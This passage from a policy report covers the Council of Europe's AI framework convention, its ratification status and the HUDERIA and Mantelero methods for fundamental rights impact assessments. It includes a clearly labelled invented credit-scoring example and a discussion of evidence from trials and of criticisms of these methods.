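A state also need not require every organisation that uses AI to carry out an assessment. According to the explanatory report, a state may assess risks at the level of regulation, by sorting uses into risk categories, at the level of the organisations involved, or both. It may also limit the organisations' duties to certain categories of system. Sorting alone would hardly satisfy Article 16, however, because a legislator cannot monitor or test an individual system by categorising it.

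Other articles support the duty. States must offer effective remedies for human rights violations and a way to complain (Article 14), and must give independent oversight bodies the powers and resources they need (Article 26). International enforcement is soft. Each party must report within two years on how it applies the treaty to public bodies and addresses risks from companies. A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, discusses problems and can make recommendations. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the treaty creates no court of its own. Hoxtell suggests that national judges and, indirectly, the European Court of Human Rights could still use the treaty to interpret existing rights.

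The treaty also does not include a method for carrying out an assessment. The Committee of Ministers had given the CAI two separate tasks, to draft a binding convention and to develop a non-binding method, which became HUDERIA. The explanatory report describes the aim of Article 16 as a uniform approach to risk, but adds that states are best placed to make regulatory choices for their own legal and social conditions and should be free to choose their methods. A shared but optional method is a compromise between uniformity and this freedom. It can also be updated more quickly as the technology changes, because an amendment to the treaty takes effect only after every party has accepted it. However, a state can ignore HUDERIA without breaking the treaty.

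### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

By October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. They are the EU, fifteen non-EU European states, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania was the latest to sign, in June 2026. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

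The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The treaty will enter into force between three and four months after both requirements are met.

Only three signatories had made declarations about private companies. Norway will apply Chapters II to VI to private companies. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures" but does not name them in its declaration. The EU will apply the same chapters through the AI Act, and notes that other EU laws may contribute.

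The European Parliament consented to the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ratification should change little for companies in the EU. For example, a private employer that screens CVs with AI does not have to carry out an FRIA under Article 27 of the AI Act. The EU can still point to the provider's duty to manage risks and the employer's duty to monitor the system, because Article 16 of the treaty does not specify who must carry out the assessment. The timing is more awkward, because the treaty could bind the EU before the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems begin. If four more ratifications, three of them from member states, arrived in December 2026, the treaty would bind the EU from April 2027, eight months before those duties begin.

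### What the flexibility bought

Critics regard the treaty as too vague and too easy to escape. Besides the choice over companies and the security exemption, federal states may reserve the right to limit their obligations for their constituent states or provinces, and any party can leave with three to four months' notice. Defenders reply that stricter terms would have discouraged countries from joining. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* describes this as a common pattern in human rights treaties, with fewer states ratifying when the provisions are more rigid.

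The reply is partly persuasive about private companies. The concession has so far won the signatures of the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom, which had all threatened to stay out. But signing does not commit a state to the treaty's obligations, and none of the five has ratified it. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump, who has also rescinded the executive order on which the American position partly rested. Only Ukraine has declared that it will use the looser option, though it is a member of the Council of Europe and one of the countries that PACE had urged to apply the treaty fully.

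The same reply cannot justify the national security exemption. The most powerful state from outside Europe wanted security covered, and the EU refused.

Flexibility could still be useful if states tighten their declarations over time, as anticipated in the explanatory report. Much depends on the first few parties, because they must agree by consensus on the Conference's rules of procedure within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The Conference then decides what national reports should look like. Other parties will be able to see whether "other appropriate measures" have any real effect if a report has to show which AI systems a country has assessed and what changed as a result, but not if a list of existing laws is enough.

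## How an assessment is carried out: HUDERIA and the methods for Article 27

Article 27 of the AI Act and Article 16 of the treaty list what an assessment should cover, but neither explains how to judge whether a risk is serious. HUDERIA is a broad process for the whole life of an AI system. Mantelero's method, designed for the FRIA, focuses on rating the risk to each right.

### From the Turing proposal to the 2026 edition

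CAHAI, the committee that did the preparatory work for the treaty, commissioned the first version of HUDERIA from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The institute's 2021 proposal included a formula for a numerical risk index and an "assurance case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a project had met its human rights goals. The final version omits the assurance case and lets users decide whether to score risks.

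The CAI, which negotiated the treaty, adopted the methodology on 28 November 2024, and the Committee of Ministers approved it the following February. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (April 2026) adds the COBRA resources, lists of questions and examples for the first stage of an assessment. Guidance on dividing responsibilities and consulting affected people was still to come.

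### The HUDERIA process

The resources for COBRA, HUDERIA's context-based risk analysis, include the example of a regional employment agency that uses AI to rank about 10,000 applicants a year for short-term public jobs. The agency would start with this analysis. Its team would describe the system's purpose, its data, the role of staff and the people it might affect.

The team then looks for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. Some come from the setting, such as a history of discriminatory hiring that the training data may reproduce. Others come from the design, such as an overall accuracy figure that hides more errors for one group. Others come from how the system is used, such as by staff who lack the training to recognise a bad ranking.

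Next, the team maps possible harms using a list of 17 areas of concern, from privacy to employment. It makes a first estimate of each harm's scale, scope, reversibility and probability. As in the UNGPs, the first three make up severity, but scope here includes how long the effects last as well as how many people they reach.

Triage, the last part of COBRA, determines how much more work the system needs. If the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights, the agency can stop there. Otherwise, the agency considers the "zero questions", which include whether an existing process would do the job better, whether the data are good enough, and whether the agency has the staff and money to control the risks.

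The answers help the team decide whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks. This is hard to reconcile with Mantelero's view that nobody may trade a high risk to rights for an economic gain. HUDERIA reduces the conflict by making incompatibility with human rights a separate reason to reject a system, but it does not require users to check for incompatibility first. They should, because there is no point weighing the benefits of a system that must be rejected anyway.

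The second element, engagement with affected people, is optional. The team identifies who may be affected, sets objectives and chooses how to involve them. It also considers how its members' backgrounds limit what they notice. A team of people with unbroken careers might not realise that the software marks down applicants who took years off to care for a parent.

In the risk and impact assessment, the team then examines how each harm could occur and rates it again in more detail. The team also looks for cumulative effects. An applicant may lose one job because of a faulty ranking at one agency, but the same fault in every agency's software could keep that person out of work.

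The mitigation plan follows an order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position and, last, compensate them. The agency might stop using career gaps in the ranking, have staff check low-ranked applications, or reopen decisions it got wrong. The plan should also name who is responsible for each measure and explain how applicants can seek a remedy.

The agency repeats the review until it retires the system. It may need to do so when there is a new data source, when the law changes, or when a shift in the labour market makes the training data out of date.

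### Democracy and the rule of law

Two of HUDERIA's 17 areas concern institutions as well as individuals. For democracy, assessors consider whether a system could deceive or intimidate voters, distort public debate, or screen out candidates and participants in public processes. For the rule of law, they consider access to justice, the independence of judges, and the bodies that hold governments to account.

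The scale of use matters particularly for effects on institutions. If almost every judge followed the recommendations of sentencing software, the courts would lose some of their independence, even if each judge were free to disagree and no single defendant could show that a trial had been unfair. HUDERIA therefore suggests giving weight to widespread and long-lasting effects on institutions. For human rights, it suggests considering both grave harm to a few people and slighter harm to many.

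The guidance is less developed on how to judge such effects. A loss of judicial independence, for example, cannot be counted the way a bank can count wrongful refusals. Assessors have a list of dangers to look for, but must rely largely on their own judgement about how serious each one is.

### What non-binding status means

HUDERIA is only guidance, so users may change the order of its elements or apply only some of them. The Council of Europe also says that HUDERIA is not an aid to interpreting the treaty or a means of implementing it, and that the COBRA resources are not best practice or minimum standards.

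A government therefore cannot prove that it has met its treaty obligations by pointing to completed HUDERIA assessments, and a bank cannot substitute one for a FRIA. An organisation that claims to have "used HUDERIA" may have done only the triage. But the method is flexible enough for a small charity as well as a ministry to use. A state could still make some or all of it compulsory in its own law.

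### Mantelero's method for the FRIA

In Mantelero's method, assessors begin in much the same way, by describing the system and its setting and listing the rights it could affect. They then rate the risk to each right at one of four levels, from low to very high.

Assessors first work out the likelihood of harm to a right by combining the harm's probability with exposure, the share of the people concerned who could suffer it. They then work out severity by combining the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome it. An hour lost on the telephone takes little effort to make up for, while a lasting injury may be impossible to reverse. Finally, they combine likelihood and severity into a risk rating for that right, choose measures to reduce the risk, and rate it again.

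Assessors do not average the ratings across rights. An average could hide one very high risk among several low ones, and would imply that good data protection can make up for discrimination.

The method treats the number of people affected as part of likelihood, whereas the UNGPs and HUDERIA treat it as part of severity. This keeps a harm's gravity separate from its reach, but a grave harm to a very small group then starts with a low exposure rating. Assessors can limit this problem by measuring exposure within the group at risk rather than among all the system's users.

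Mantelero's May 2026 advice note adapts the method to the ethics review of research projects, with one questionnaire for researchers and another for the experts who review their proposals. The note is not official EU guidance. Mantelero also led the development of a FRIA model for the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, which presented it to the Catalan parliament in January 2025.

### A worked example: credit scoring

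All the figures and ratings in this example are invented. A bank uses AI to score 40,000 loan applicants, of whom 2,000 have "thin" credit files, meaning little or no record of past borrowing. The system wrongly refuses 12 per cent of these 2,000 people and 4 per cent of the other 38,000. That makes 240 wrongful refusals in the first group, where a 4 per cent rate would have produced 80. Many of the people with thin files are recent immigrants, so the gap may amount to indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin.

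The bank numbers the levels from 1 (low) to 4 (very high) and multiplies them in pairs. A product of 1 or 2 counts as low, 3 or 4 as medium, 6 to 9 as high, and 12 or 16 as very high. This rule is also invented for the example.

For non-discrimination, the bank rates probability as high because it has measured the gap, and exposure as medium because the error affects about one in eight of the group. It rates gravity as high because a refused applicant can lose a home or a business, and effort as medium because the applicant can complain or try another bank.

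For data protection, the main risk is that employees will see private details in the account records the system reads. Few employees have access, so probability is low, but the system reads everyone's records, so exposure is very high.

The bank then has an employee check every refusal of an applicant with a thin file before it takes effect. This cuts wrongful refusals in the group from 12 to 5 per cent, or from 240 people to 100.

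| Right | Probability | Exposure | Likelihood | Gravity | Effort | Severity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination, before review | High | Medium | High | High | Medium | High | **High** |
| Non-discrimination, after review | Medium | Low | Low | High | Medium | High | **Medium** |
| Data protection, before review | Low | Very high | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | **Medium** |
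| Data protection, after review | Low | Very high | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | **Medium** |

Human review makes discrimination less likely but no less severe. Each of the 100 people still wrongly refused loses as much as before, and a medium rating does not make their treatment lawful. The data protection rating stays the same only if the bank restricts what the reviewers can see. The bank also has to confirm the 5 per cent figure in practice, because reviewers who trust the score too much will approve its mistakes.

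Under HUDERIA's zero questions, the bank would also ask whether its existing process, perhaps with loan officers handling thin files from the start, would serve these applicants better. It could consult people with thin files, who might point out that the system ignores their years of rent receipts.

To identify cumulative effects, the bank would ask whether its competitors use the same software. If they do, a refused applicant cannot simply go elsewhere, and the medium rating for effort is too low. Restoration would mean reopening the applications already refused. Under the rule of law heading, the bank would check whether applicants learn enough about a refusal to challenge it. The effect on democracy would probably be negligible. A careful bank could include most of this in a FRIA, but Article 27 does not require it to.

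### Evidence from trials

Little evidence shows whether these methods reduce harm. In the Dutch government's fundamental rights and algorithms impact assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch), one of the earlier tools, a team discusses why it wants an algorithm, what data and model it will use, how it will use the results, and whether any interference with fundamental rights is justified. In 2024, Utrecht University and government advisers published lessons from fifteen of these assessments at Dutch public bodies. They did not compare the assessed algorithms with unassessed ones, so they could not measure how the assessments affected the people concerned.

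The Catalan working group tested its model on five real cases, according to APDCAT. The published cases include a tool for managing employees, a system that analyses medical images for cancer treatment and a voice assistant for older people. A Croatian edition of the guide, *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025), lists employees of CaixaBank, a Spanish bank, and of the town council of Sant Feliu de Llobregat among its authors.

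When the model was launched, Mantelero criticised some rival methods as untested or lacking detailed evidence of their performance, in a statement published by his university, the Politecnico di Torino. The five cases show that organisations can apply his method to real systems. They are weaker evidence of how well it performs, because the group that developed the method also tested it. A stronger trial would compare two independent teams' ratings of the same system, then check a year later which harms had occurred.

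The 2026 edition of HUDERIA includes no pilot results. Nor are there results yet from the AI Office's trial of its draft FRIA template.

More is known about what organisations do without a set method. FRA's 2025 study drew on 38 interviews held in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025, and on input from 18 members of the public. None of the providers or deployers in the study assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. The AI Act's duties did not yet apply, so these organisations were not breaking it.

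Many of their checks were informal. One organisation that used AI to search for information about asylum seekers' countries of origin treated respect for the right to asylum as an "unspoken premise". An employer tested its system for gender and age bias, but the results led to no new measures. Nobody interviewed about recruitment systems mentioned the right to work, and nobody interviewed about policing mentioned the presumption of innocence.

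The interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to prevent harm, although FRA warns that people tend to trust a system's output too much. The interviews show that experienced organisations can overlook the right most closely connected to their own work, but the sample is too small to show how common any of these practices are across Europe.

### Do questionnaires become box-ticking?

Several civil society groups fear that the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) will be reduced to a checklist. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to do this "inherently dangerous". *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), published by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, argues against relying only on a closed questionnaire. It calls for discussion with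 affected groups, reasons for each decision, and a real possibility of halting deployment.

Several organisations that would have to carry out assessments asked for a template or checklist when FRA interviewed them. One said it would help them consider risks they might otherwise overlook. The interviews support this argument, since recruiters overlooked the right to work and a question about it would at least have made them consider it.

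A form is therefore useful for making sure that assessors consider each right, but it cannot ensure that their answers are true. The danger comes less from using a questionnaire than from including questions that an organisation can answer without investigating anything. For example, an organisation could answer yes to "Is there human oversight?" without checking, but it would need evidence to say how many of the system's refusals staff overturned last month, and why.

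### Can anyone score a right?

Critics of scoring can object that the bank multiplies its ratings as though a "very high" harm were four times as bad as a "low" one, without evidence that it is. The ratings also depend on debatable choices. If the bank measured exposure among all 40,000 applicants, the 240 wrongful refusals would be 0.6 per cent of the group, and exposure would be low instead of medium. If it also decided that applicants could easily find a loan elsewhere, effort would be low too. Together, these changes would reduce the first rating for non-discrimination from high to medium, even though the bank had done nothing for its applicants.

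Measuring bias involves similar choices. One employer told FRA that ten different metrics could give "10 different stories". Others lacked the sensitive data needed to test for bias, as the bank would if it did not know its applicants' ethnic origin.

Supporters of rating can reply that an organisation with limited time has to set priorities, and that written ratings make its reasoning easier to challenge. An equality body can dispute an exposure rating of "low" more easily than a general assurance that the risks are acceptable. Ratings also let the bank compare the risks before and after human review, provided it uses the same definitions both times.

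This is a good defence of using ratings to set priorities and record judgements, but it does not justify using them as a pass mark. FRA notes that organisations can assess risks to rights but that only courts can ultimately decide whether a violation has occurred.

### Should organisations assess themselves?

An organisation that wants to use a system has a reason to find it harmless, and some of the people FRA interviewed were quick to conclude that theirs was. One provider in education saw no risk to fundamental rights because its system did not replace human judgement. A school's letter to parents described its AI analyses of their children's reading as "completely objective", although other interviewees acknowledged that such systems could misjudge children who spoke another language at home. Even people working with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk.

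Handing the whole task to outsiders would create other problems. The deployer knows how its staff use the system and can change the procedure, while a consultant might see only the documents the deployer chose to provide. An outside assessor whom the deployer selects and pays may also hesitate to deliver bad news.

It is better for the deployer to carry out the assessment and someone independent to check it, as FRA favours. The research ethics note provides for such a check by giving reviewers their own questionnaire, but Article 27 does not guarantee one. For the bank, a useful check would include the error rates for each group and a sample of refused applications, because the completed form alone would not reveal a mistaken 5 per cent.
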